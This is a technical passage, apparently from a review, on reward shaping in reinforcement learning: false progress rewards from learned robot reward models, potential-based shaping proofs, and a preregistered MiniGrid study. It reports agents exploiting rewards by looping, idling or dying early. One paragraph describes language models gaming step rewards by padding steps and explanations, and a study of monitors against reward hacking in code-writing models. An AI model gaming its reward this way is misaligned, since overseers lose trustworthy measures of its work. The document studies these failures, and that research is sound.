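Huang and colleagues also compared missing rewards with false ones. They started with an exact reward for reaching each subgoal. In one version they removed some of these rewards, and in the other they kept them all but added a single reward of 0.1 in various wrong places. Missing rewards left the agent with less guidance, but false rewards did more damage because they drew it to places it didn't need to go.

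Making the reward harder to earn helped in some games. Pixl2R's score in Minigrid rose from 12.4 to 31.2 when an agent could earn the reward only once per instruction, and only for a similarity above a strict threshold. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the score changed little, from 0.142 to 0.137. These limits reduced false rewards but also made rewards rarer overall, so the original problem of sparse guidance remained.

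### False progress on real robots

Similar false positives appear in recent robot reward models. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a video in which a robot had to place a toy monkey on a towel. The monkey was still hanging above the towel at the end, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. A robot trained on such scores would have no incentive to let go of the monkey. In another video, the robot opened a drawer, but the model gave it only 2 out of 5.

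*VLAW* (2026) found that a smaller vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. It therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.8. On 40 hand-labelled attempts, this substantially reduced false successes. A stricter threshold can also reject real successes, and 40 attempts are too few to reveal rare errors that a robot might find over thousands of attempts.

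*ProgAgent* (2026) attributes false positives partly to states that look familiar but the agent has never explored. For instance, a camera image gives limited information about depth, so a gripper in front of a block can look much like one holding it. If the training videos contain only real grasps, the model has had no chance to learn the difference.

*RARM* measures how much reward a failure can collect by comparing one successful and one failed attempt at folding a cloth. For each model tested, an attempt earned one point every time the model's progress estimate reached a new maximum, and the failed attempt's total was divided by the successful one's.

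| Model | Points for failure ÷ points for success |
|---|---|
| GVL | 0.97 |
| Robometer | 0.88 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.84 |
| VIP | 0.82 |
| RARM | 0.50 |
| RARM without its confidence check | 1.89 |

With GVL, the failed attempt earned almost as much as the successful one. RARM ignores uncertain estimates, and without this check the failed attempt earned nearly twice as much. But the table covers only one pair of attempts, and the scoring rule is close to RARM's own. The rule also counts a tiny new maximum the same as a large one, which exaggerates the effect of small fluctuations in the other models.

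The false progress matters more when the same model also decides whether the task is complete. Tan and colleagues wanted their robots to train without constant human supervision, so their system gives the completion reward whenever estimated progress reaches 0.95. A robot that produced a false reading of 0.95 would earn both the progress reward and the completion reward. The potential-based form does not prevent this, because it preserves the best policy only for the given completion signal, and here that signal is wrong. The model correctly classified the outcomes of 167 out of 180 recorded attempts, which is a good result for recordings, but training favours whatever behaviour produces the remaining errors.

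### Learned rewards that agents did not exploit

Several learned progress rewards have nevertheless improved performance on the real task. On eight real-robot tasks, Tan and colleagues report 95.2 per cent success with their learned reward and 68.0 per cent with a sparse one. The two systems used different training algorithms, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. In simulation, the final success rates were almost equal, at 81.0 and 79.9 per cent, but agents got close to those rates after 395 attempts with the learned reward and 560 with the sparse one.

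*RARM* reports gains on real robots after only 30 practice attempts per task. The robot then picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 tests, compared with 9 when trained with a sparse success reward, and passed an object between its two arms in 14 of 30, compared with 5.

The way RARM turns images into rewards explains part of the difference. It compares the last five frames with every part of a successful demonstration and takes the position of the best match as the agent's current progress. If the match is weaker than a threshold calibrated on the demonstration, the progress estimate stays the same. The agent earns 1 when progress exceeds its previous maximum and 0 otherwise, so it gains nothing by repeating a stage or waiting in a state that resembles success.

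Agents trained with this rule did better than agents rewarded directly with the similarity score at every step. Both versions used the same network and task-success signal, and both trained from scratch for a million steps on nine simulated tasks. Removing only the confidence check also reduced performance on the two tasks where this was tested, and an overly strict check suppressed useful progress. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the cloth-folding example because here agents trained on the rewards.

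Learned rewards can also be less reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Tan and colleagues adapt their model to each new task with one human demonstration. Without this step, average success on three tasks fell from 85.0 to 63.2 per cent, and the model sometimes rewarded poor actions and penalised good ones.

The real robots also had few chances to find errors in the reward. They trained for between 30 and about 150 attempts, and those in the RARM experiments started from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. The million-step simulations show that a learned reward can still work over a much longer search, but the reward may contain errors even when the success rate is high, because a high success rate only shows that the agent didn't come to depend on one during that training.

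Another option is to learn only from recordings. In one experiment, *Grana* computes its progress rewards on actions that robots have already taken, so the policy can't seek out misleading states while it learns. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained on recordings may still choose actions that the data don't cover, because its value estimates for them are too high. *Event2Reward* instead lets the agent practise, and adds learned progress to a separate environment reward for completing the task. A false progress estimate can then mislead the agent during the task, but it can't trigger the reward for completing it.

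### Step-by-step rewards for language models

A language model can earn more from a step-by-step reward by writing more steps. If a reward model gives every plausible step 0.8 and training adds up the scores, a ten-step solution earns 8. Restating ten earlier steps would raise the total to 16 without improving the answer, much as an agent in a maze earns more by going round again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a language model that similarly learns to write long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. More frequent feedback doesn't necessarily prevent hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares two rewards for a model that writes code, one given only for passing every test and the other proportional to the share of tests passed. Hacking began slightly later with the proportional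 reward, but the delay was not statistically significant and the eventual level of hacking was about the same. Both rewards came from running tests, so the experiment isolates the effect of denser feedback from the errors that a learned step score would add.

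## Potential-based shaping and why it preserves the best policy

Cycling and waiting pay only because some routes collect more distance reward than others. Ng and colleagues proposed a form of shaping reward that removes this difference. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential* Φ, usually higher nearer the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

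on top of the task reward, so it gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls. Here γ has to be the same discount factor that the agent uses to add up its rewards. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa, whatever numbers the designer chooses for Φ. This property is known as *policy invariance*, and shaping of this form as *potential-based shaping*.

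### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Take an episode of three moves, from s₀ to s₃. After discounting, the three shaping rewards are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potential of each state in between appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves, so it drops out of the sum. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. For an episode of T moves the total is

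γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term disappears if the final state has a potential of 0. In an episode that never ends, it also disappears if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γ^T shrinks towards 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

If moves have random outcomes, the same holds on average, so under any policy the value of a state becomes

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

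On the open grid, the shortest route is worth about 0.90, and a route that arrives on the fiftieth move is worth about 0.61. If the start has a potential of −1, shaping raises these values to 1.90 and 1.61. The gap is still 0.29, so a near-optimal policy falls short of the best one by the same amount with or without shaping.

A second proof works directly on the optimal values. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E is the average over possible next states:

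Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every next action a′, it can move inside the maximum, which gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max( Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′) ) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with shaping, and its solution is Q − Φ. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in a state, so the best action does not change.

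The telescoping proof has the advantage of not depending on what the agent can see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar apply it to agents that see only a small patch of the grid, while the training program computes potentials from the whole map.

In their grid, the agent that shuttles between two cells forever earns less than it would by going to the goal, even though each loop earns a positive shaping reward. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by the starting distance, so it is −1 at the start. A loop of six actions from there earns 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 0.06, and repeating it forever earns a discounted total of exactly 1. Going to the goal also earns 1 from shaping, plus the task reward.

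Some agents in the experiment received the same straight-line distances in this form. By the end, their average success rate was 97 per cent on the grid with a wall and 61 per cent on the grid with lava. No agent given the approach-only bonus learned either task.

### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment in which adding it gives a suboptimal policy the highest return. The reward may still be harmless in other environments.

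Suppose two routes lead from the same start to the same goal, and a bonus adds 0.3 more in total to the second route than to the first. The bonus reverses the agent's choice if the first route is otherwise worth 0.1 more, but not if it is worth 0.5 more. On the open grid, shuttling earned more total reward than the direct trip with the full approach-only bonus and less with half the bonus, although neither version of the bonus is potential-based.

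The theorem's wording allows for "further assumptions" about the task, and with enough of them other bonuses can preserve the best policy. The converse therefore matters most to a designer who knows little about the environment. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the best policy, but it gives the agent no new guidance.

### Turning a learned distance into a potential

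For a learned distance d, the natural potential is

Φ(s) = −α d(s, goal)

and the shaping reward is then α[ d(s, goal) − γ d(s′, goal) ]. With α = 1 and γ = 0.99, a push that reduces a latent distance from 1.2 to 0.6 earns 1.2 − 0.594, or about 0.61. Undoing it costs about 0.59.

Errors in the distance no longer change which policy is best. In the five-cell corridor, the plain Laplacian distances on the way to the goal were 1.20, 1.20, 1.29, 0.74 and 0. Ignoring discounting, the four moves earn 0, −0.09, 0.55 and 0.74. The second move is still penalized even though it leads toward the goal, but the rewards add up to 1.20, as they do on any other route from the same end of the corridor to the goal.

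In the pit example, the start, at distance 10, now has a potential of −10α, and the goal and the pit both have a potential of 0. The agent earns α at each of ten steps on the direct route, or the whole 10α at once by stepping into the pit.

| α | Goal | Pit | Goal, distances × 10 | Pit, distances × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
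| 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 5.00 |

The goal is ahead by 1 in every row, with either encoder. No α can reverse the order, whereas an α of 0.03 did under the per-step penalty. The sudden 10α at the pit can still mislead an agent early in training, but not one that has learned the true values.

There is some evidence that potential-based shaping makes the scale of the shaping term less critical in practice too. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that, on a simulated humanoid robot, potential-based terms were significantly more robust to scaling than ordinary shaping terms, and so easier to tune.

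Potential-based shaping doesn't help when there is no task reward, as in RIG. If RIG's latent distance were used as a potential, every policy would earn the same return, −Φ(s₀), and would therefore be optimal. Shaping preserves the best policy for an existing task reward, so it can't make a proxy reward safe when the proxy is the agent's only reward.

### The potential at the end of an episode

Everything so far assumes that the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) is 0. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of what can happen when it isn't. One end state has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ, and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ. The first therefore gives the higher shaped reward whenever γ is greater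 than 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its task reward is 0.

A learned distance can easily produce such a case. Suppose the pit looks like the goal photograph, so its latent distance is 0, while the real goal's distance is 2 because the light has changed. With α = 1, no discounting and a start at distance 10, reaching the goal earns 1 + 8 = 9 and falling into the pit earns 10. Setting both final potentials to 0 raises the goal's total to 11 and leaves the pit's at 10.

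Setting the final *shaping reward* to 0 instead of the final potential does not work, as Grześ explains, although he had suggested it in earlier work. Without a shaping reward on the last move, the sum stops one state earlier and leaves γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}), so the agent can gain reward by ending the episode from a state with a high potential. With a final potential of 0, the last move earns −Φ(s_{T−1}), which cancels that term once discounted.

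The potential at a time limit must also be chosen. Grześ counts any state at which an episode stops as terminal for that episode, even if it has an ordinary potential in other episodes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to 0 only at the goal and in lava, and leave it unchanged when time runs out. Their leftover term is small because it is multiplied by 0.99³²⁴, which is about 0.04. With γ = 0.999 that factor would be about 0.72, and the agent would have a real incentive to be near the goal when time runs out. Which treatment is right depends on whether the task ends at the limit or the program merely stops recording. In the second case, a learning algorithm can estimate the value of continuing from the last state, and the shaping sum then continues too.

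### Potentials that change during training

The proof by Ng and colleagues assumes a fixed potential, but an encoder that trains alongside the agent keeps changing Φ. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to this case. They attach a time to each potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. Each visit then contributes the same number twice, with opposite signs, and the sum over an episode that never ends is −Φ(s₀, t₀), as before. In episodes that do end, the final potential still has to be 0.

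The program therefore has to store the potential it computed when the agent arrived in a state. Suppose that potential was −5, and an encoder update then changes it to −8. The next shaping reward must still subtract −5. If the program recomputes the potential and subtracts −8, the agent receives 3 more than it should because of a network change unrelated to its behaviour.

Earlier researchers had argued that the agent's policy could not converge until the potential had converged. Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not require the potential to converge, and they demonstrated this with random potentials that never stabilise. By the same argument, a progress score that fluctuates between frames does not let the agent gain extra reward by repeating a cycle, provided that the program computes one score per visit and uses it for both the arrival and the departure.

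### Equivalent to a different starting point

It may seem odd that a reward can guide an agent without changing what is best for it. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and corrects them after each move. The correction is a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

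Wiewiora compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that receives none but whose starting estimates are higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Given the same experience, both learners make identical corrections to their estimates.

For example, suppose an action takes the agent from a state with a potential of −3 to one with a potential of −2, with no task reward and no discounting. The shaped learner starts at 0 everywhere and receives a shaping reward of 1, so its error is 1. The unshaped learner starts at −3 in the first state and −2 in the second, so its error is −2 − (−3), also 1. If each corrects half its error, the shaped learner's estimate for the first state becomes 0.5 and the unshaped learner's becomes −2.5, so they are still 3 apart.

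The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all agents choose by comparing the values of actions, so they behave identically with either table. Potential-based shaping is in effect a first guess at the values, which the agent can correct with experience. Wiewiora concludes that a designer with a table of states might as well initialize the table with the potential. Shaping is more useful when there are too many states to list, since setting a network's initial output is less straightforward.

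Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence no longer holds when the potential changes during training, because an initial table can't include later changes.

If the potential works as a first guess at each state's value, the ideal potential is the state's true optimal value. Ng and colleagues point out that the optimal value with shaping is then 0 everywhere, which makes learning easy. On the open grid, a cell d moves from the goal would have a potential of 0.99^(d−1). Every correct move then earns a total reward of 0 and every wrong move earns less, so the agent can recognise a mistake after one step.

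The 1999 experiments approximated this ideal by hand. In one grid world, each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random direction. An attempt to move toward the goal gains about 0.8 cells on average, so the estimated value is minus the distance in cells divided by 0.8. This in effect sets α to 1.25. A designer whose latent distance has no units can't derive α from the task in this way.

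In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal alone would be a poor guide there, so the potential counted stages:

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t an estimate of the steps that the task takes. Collecting a flag raises the potential by t/5. The count of flags has to be part of the state, or else one location would need several potentials at once.

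### An attempt to convert any bonus

Designers often want to give a bonus that is not the change in any potential, such as a reward for the robot gripping the cup. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert an arbitrary bonus into potential-based form. Behboudian's lecture slides, *Different Approaches for Reward Shaping* (2019), summarise the method. During training, the agent learns a potential Φ(s, a) that depends on the action as well as the state. It learns this potential as if it were a value function, with the negative of the bonus as its reward. Once the agent has learned it, γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the intended bonus on average.

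The guarantee was supposed to carry over, but Behboudian and colleagues later proved that it can fail. A potential that depends only on the state lowers all the actions there by the same amount. One that depends on the action lowers them by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares them:

best action = the a with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

The correction is necessary even though the original method starts with potentials of 0, because the correction uses the current potential, which is no longer 0 once the agent has learned it.

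A two-action example shows the failure. Actions A and B both end the episode. A has a task reward of 1, and B has a task reward of 0 but a designer's bonus of 2. The learned potential of B is −2, so its shaping reward is 0 − (−2) = 2, and the agent prefers B by 2 to 1. Adding the potentials back gives 1 for A and 0 for B, which is the correct order, but then the bonus has no influence on the agent's final choice. Without that step, the conversion gives the agent the original bonus with all its faults, so an agent given the bicycle's bonus can again learn to ride in circles.

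### Minimum action distance as a potential

Steccanella and Jonsson (2022), in *State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a learned distance in potential-based form. Their encoder φ estimates the *minimum action distance*, the fewest actions the agent needs to get from one state to another. A recording gives only an upper limit on this distance. If the agent got from s to s′ in 30 steps, the shortest route takes 30 or fewer.

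For each pair of states in a recording, with n steps between them, the encoder's training penalises

[ (D − n)² + max(0, D − n)² ] / n²

where D is the latent distance. The second term charges extra when D exceeds the recorded number of steps, and dividing by n² gives short, reliable stretches more weight. If one recording connects two states in 12 steps and another in 30, the penalty is smallest at D = 13.3. A network trained on plain squared error, such as that of Hartikainen and colleagues, would settle on the average of 21. Like commute time, however, the distance is the same in both directions.

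The potential of a state is −D, the negative of its distance to a chosen goal state. Steccanella and Jonsson trained agents with and without the shaping on four standard control tasks, with ten random seeds and 200,000 steps each. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents with shaping learned faster and reached a higher final reward. Shaping made little difference in the other three tasks.

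They blame the choice of goal for those three results. In CartPole, for example, a cart has to keep a pole upright, and the goal state was an upright pole with the cart at rest in the centre. The task reward doesn't depend on where the cart is, so the potential favoured a position that didn't matter. This did no visible harm, as one would expect from the theorem.

The MountainCar gain is less impressive than it looks because the comparison doesn't count the experience used to train the encoder. The encoder learned from 100 recordings of an agent that was already learning the same task, and the best of these reached the top in about 112 steps. The shaping formula also treats terminal states like any other state. An episode can end at many combinations of position and speed, but only the chosen goal state has a distance of 0, so the guarantee strictly holds only if the program sets the distance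 to 0 for the other terminal states.

### Potentials from a vision-language model

In June 2026, Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, applied the idea to a sentence instead of a goal state. Their system, VLM-PBRS, shows a small vision-language model two camera images and a description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to it. A second network then learns a score r for each image, such that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

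e^{rᵢ} / ( e^{rᵢ} + e^{rⱼ} )

A score one point higher thus means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The potential is

Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s))

where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and terminal states have a potential of 0. When the agent steps into a terminal goal, it gives up its potential and earns the task reward of 1, and the factor 0.9 ensures that this step still earns at least 0.1 in total. Without it, the potential could come so close to 1 that the step earned almost nothing.

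Training alternates between practice and labelling. The system collects 20 comparisons at a time, updates the score network and recomputes the shaping rewards of stored steps. Müller and Kudenko tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with five training runs per method. As one baseline, they used RL-VLM-F, which also learns scores from a vision-language model's preferences, but they added its scores directly to the task reward.

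On five tasks, VLM-PBRS learned faster than an agent with the task reward alone. Directly added scores did about as well on two of them, opening a window and opening a microwave. The direct scores interfered with learning a good policy on the other three, which were pressing a button, turning a burner knob and flipping a light switch. Since the two systems use similar labels, the form of the reward probably explains much of the gap, although the potential also has an upper limit that the direct scores lack.

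The labels were often wrong, with the vision-language models picking the right image between 55 and 75 per cent of the time on the five tasks. On the four tasks that used one of the two models, that model chose the second image at least 80 per cent of the time. For opening a drawer and opening a door, accuracy was 48 and 49 per cent, no better than always giving the same answer. VLM-PBRS still did slightly better there than the task reward alone. The direct scores lacked this protection against doing worse than the task reward alone.

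To test the effect of label quality separately, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with true labels and flipped a chosen share of them, running the door task 20 times per setting. Agents learned faster with more accurate labels, with clear gains once at least 60 per cent were correct. When most labels were wrong, agents did worse at first than those given only the task reward, because the potential steered them away from the door. Yet even with every label wrong, they eventually learned the task and overtook the agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that any steady push, even in the wrong direction, may have made exploration more efficient.

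In all of these tasks, the simulator supplied a correct task reward because it records the exact position of the door or switch. A robot in a real kitchen would have to detect success itself, and the guarantee would not protect against errors in that detection.

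## What the policy guarantee does not cover

Potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but an agent that is still learning doesn't know that ranking. It works from rough estimates, which it corrects using the rewards from single steps or short sequences of steps. Two shaping rewards with the same best policy can therefore get the agent there at very different speeds, or leave it stuck on the way. Bahrpeyma separates two questions: whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one, and whether the shaped task is easier to solve. Ng and colleagues' theorem answers the first, but the second has only partial answers, each for a particular kind of shaping.

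### A reward for standing still

The shaping reward for a single step has two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets measures progress. The other part depends only on where the agent ends up, so the agent receives it even if it hasn't moved. Since γ − 1 is negative, this second part is positive wherever the potential is negative, as any potential of the form −αd is. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that an agent in their grid therefore earns a small reward for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall, and that this reward grows with distance from the goal.

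At the start of the grid the potential is −1 and an idle step earns 0.01. Compare an agent that idles there for all 324 steps with one that reaches the goal in 20:

| Total reward, including the task reward | Idle for 324 steps | Goal in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted | 0.96 | 1.78 |
| Undiscounted | 3.24 | 2.04 |

The theorem is about discounted totals, which are clearly higher when the agent reaches the goal. The undiscounted totals are higher for the failed episodes than for the successful ones, and a designer could see this because training charts often show undiscounted reward per episode. A learned distance can make the effect larger. At a latent distance of 8 with α = 1, every idle step earns 0.08.

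With a positive potential, the same term can become a penalty. Suppose a robot's potential is a progress score between 0 and 1, and the robot advances at the pace of a 200-step demonstration, gaining 0.005 per step. With γ = 0.99, its shaping reward is 0.005 − 0.01Φ(s′), which is negative for the whole second half of the task. Idling would earn an even lower reward, so advancing is still better, but the agent has to try both to learn this.

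### Why the starting estimates matter

The sign of a reward matters because an agent compares the actions it has tried with those it hasn't. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this for the first correction that Q-learning makes. If every estimate starts at the same value Q₀, and R′ is the sum of the task and shaping rewards, the first correction moves the estimate towards R′ + γQ₀. The estimate therefore rises only if

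R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

The agent repeats an action when its estimate rises, because the action then looks better than the untried ones, and tries something else when the estimate falls.

Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal value of each cell as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, so that every correct move earned a total of exactly 0. The agent learned quickly with starting estimates of 0, but with estimates of 1 or −1 it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. At 1, the estimate for a correct move falls on the first try, so the agent abandons it and has to go through all the alternatives, possibly several times. At −1, a wrong move can look better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps choosing it.

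Their remedy is to shift the potential by a constant. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state adds b to every shaping reward except the one for the last step. With γ = 0.95 and b = 1, the potential falls by 20, and an idle step gains 0.95 × (−20) + 20 = 1. The right choice of b cancels both the starting estimate and the task's constant reward per step, r:

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

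One experiment used a grid where only the goal gave a task reward, with starting value estimates of −1, 0 and 1. For each starting estimate, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when the constant added to the potential matched that estimate. The potential ranked the cells perfectly in every run, so the difference came from the constant, which does not change which policy is optimal.

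The shift also mattered for deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network. In MountainCar, where every step gives a reward of −1, the formula gives a b of about 1. That value produced the best policies, and b = 0 was the only other setting that solved the task reliably. In CartPole, where every step gives a reward of 1, agents with b at or below 0 learned faster than agents without shaping, while those with a positive b hardly kept the pole up. A designer can't simply set a network's starting estimates, because training on some states also changes the estimates for states the agent has never visited.

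Small improvements can still earn a reward with the wrong sign after a constant shift, because the size of the per-step term varies with the potential. Müller and Kudenko therefore make the potential grow exponentially with the original score, using 32 to the power Φ in their experiments. Once the shift has cancelled the starting estimates and the constant reward, the sign of the shaping reward depends only on how much Φ changes. With γ = 0.99, any gain above about 0.003 earns a positive reward wherever it occurs, so the robot that gains 0.005 per step would be rewarded at every step. The rewards are also about 32 times larger at the end of the task than at the beginning, which makes α harder to choose.

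### A reward for ending the episode

The guarantee requires a potential of 0 at every terminal state. If the potential is negative everywhere else, the agent gets a positive shaping reward of −Φ(s) for stepping from state s into any terminal state, including a fatal one. In the lava version of the grid, an agent halfway to the goal by straight-line distance gets about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

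As in the pit example, this makes no difference over the whole episode, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or succeeds. But the 0.5 arrives immediately, and an untrained agent can't yet estimate the rewards it gives up by dying.

Müller and Kudenko derive limits on the potential that would prevent this. If the starting estimates are 0 and only the goal gives a task reward, of 1, then for every non-terminal state

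0 < Φ(s) < 1

If Φ(s) is below 0, the agent earns reward for entering a bad terminal state. If Φ(s) is above 1, the agent loses reward by entering the goal, because the last step earns 1 − Φ(s). No choice of α brings a negative distance within these limits, because α changes the distance's size but not its sign.

Shifting the potential upwards can penalise dying, but it also penalises the last step into the goal. With Φ = 1 − (steps to the goal)/12 on Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, an agent is penalised if it dies closer to the goal than it started, and the last step into the goal has a shaping reward of −11/12. The task reward shrinks as the agent takes longer, so the last step earns a positive total only if the agent arrives in fewer than 30 steps. An untrained agent that reaches the goal by chance after 100 steps gets a total of about −0.19 for that last step.

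A large downward shift causes the opposite problem. When Müller and Kudenko gave their grid a reward of −1 per step, the matching shift lowered the potentials by about 20, so the last step of any episode earned about 20. They also treated the time limit as an ending, so some agents kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had run out of time. Agents trained with this shift either learned very quickly or didn't learn at all.

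### The MiniGrid experiment

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how much these effects matter in practice. They *preregistered* the main experiments, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before training any agents. The study has 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, ten per condition. It uses two tasks from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds: SimpleCrossing, the version with the wall, and LavaCrossing, the version with the lava. In both tasks, the layout changes every episode.

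The agent sees only a patch of seven by seven or five by five cells and has no memory. It learns with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that updates the policy from fresh batches of experience. Only the reward differed between conditions:

- the task reward alone
- a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal
- a potential based on the shortest path around the barrier
- the straight-line potential, lowered by a further 0.118 in cells beside lava
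- the approach-only bonus, which allows profitable cycles
- the shortest-path potential shifted up by 1, which they added after seeing the first results

The main measure is the area under the success curve (AUC). It is the average success rate over the course of training, from 0 to 1, so it rewards learning early as well as learning well. On LavaCrossing the results were as follows, where "early deaths" is the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava:

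| Reward | AUC, 7×7 view | AUC, 5×5 view | Early deaths, 7×7 | Early deaths, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.225 | 0.187 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.533 | 0.582 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.289 | 0.430 |
| Straight-line, lowered near lava | 0.47 | – | 0.563 | – |
| Approach-only bonus | 0.00 | – | 0.077 | – |

The shortest-path potential beat the straight-line one by 0.39 with the larger view and 0.34 with the smaller one. It also beat the task reward alone, by 0.27 with the larger view and 0.35 with the smaller one, though the 0.27 difference was barely significant (p = 0.0499). The straight-line potential did not differ detectably from the task reward alone. All three rewards have the same best policy, so these differences come entirely from learning.

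The shortest-path potential seems to have helped agents find the opening because it rises along the route through it. With the task reward alone, deaths were common only at the beginning. Later failures were mostly timeouts, and in 88 per cent of those the agent was still on the near side of the lava. It had learned to avoid the lava but not to find the opening. With the shortest-path potential, 6 per cent of final test episodes timed out on the near side, compared with 23 per cent with the straight-line potential.

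The early deaths match the prediction about terminal states. With the larger view, the straight-line potential more than doubled them. The shortest-path potential has the same flaw but raised them much less, probably because it leads the agent towards the opening, while the straight-line potential leads it up to the lava. Lowering the potential beside the lava as a warning did not help. The lava's potential has to be 0, so a lower potential in the cell beside it makes the step into the lava earn 0.118 more. It also penalises the approach to the opening, which is in line with the lava. The death rates were not among the preregistered comparisons, so they are weaker evidence than the AUC results.

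The 20 agents with the approach-only bonus rarely died early, but none learned to reach the goal. When they took their preferred action at each step, they moved in loops in almost every episode. In episodes that ran out of time, they collected 11.0 to 11.5 in bonuses, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 for agents with the straight-line potential.

On SimpleCrossing, shaping had little room to improve learning. With the larger view, the task reward alone gave an AUC of 0.89, and both potentials came within 0.01 of it. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.82 (p = 0.002). Potential-based shaping can therefore slow learning, even though these agents succeeded in nearly all their final test episodes.

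Khabibullaev and Dandekar also asked whether shaping helps more when the agent has a smaller view. They compared how many steps successful agents took from the barrier to the goal and found no detectable effect of view size, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

The study covers two small tasks, one algorithm and one set of PPO settings, which were not tuned for each reward. Different settings might narrow or reverse some of the gaps. The shortest-path potential came from a complete map that the agent never saw. The experiment shows how an accurate distance compares with one that ignores obstacles, and a learned distance could fall anywhere between the two.

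### Loops without an explanation

The strangest result came from SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, where all ten agents with the task reward alone learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential never did. Those three went round in loops until time ran out in almost every training episode. The other seven learned the task well.

The per-step term, a small reward for idling, seemed to cause the failures. In the three failed runs, agents collected 2.51 to 2.77 in undiscounted reward when an episode ran out of time, but only 2.11 to 2.14 when they reached the goal. If they were looping to collect the reward for idling, reversing its sign should have stopped them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore trained ten more agents with the potential shifted up by 1, which turns that reward into a penalty.

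Two of the ten runs still never learned. In the eight that did, timed-out episodes now lost 0.61 to 0.85 in shaping rewards and successful ones lost only 0.10 to 0.16, so the shift changed the incentives as intended. Yet loops were about as common as before, and the AUC was 0.32 below that of the task reward alone. Progress was also slow at first, with half of the runs below 5 per cent success after 500,000 steps. The penalty for reaching the goal slowly may have contributed.

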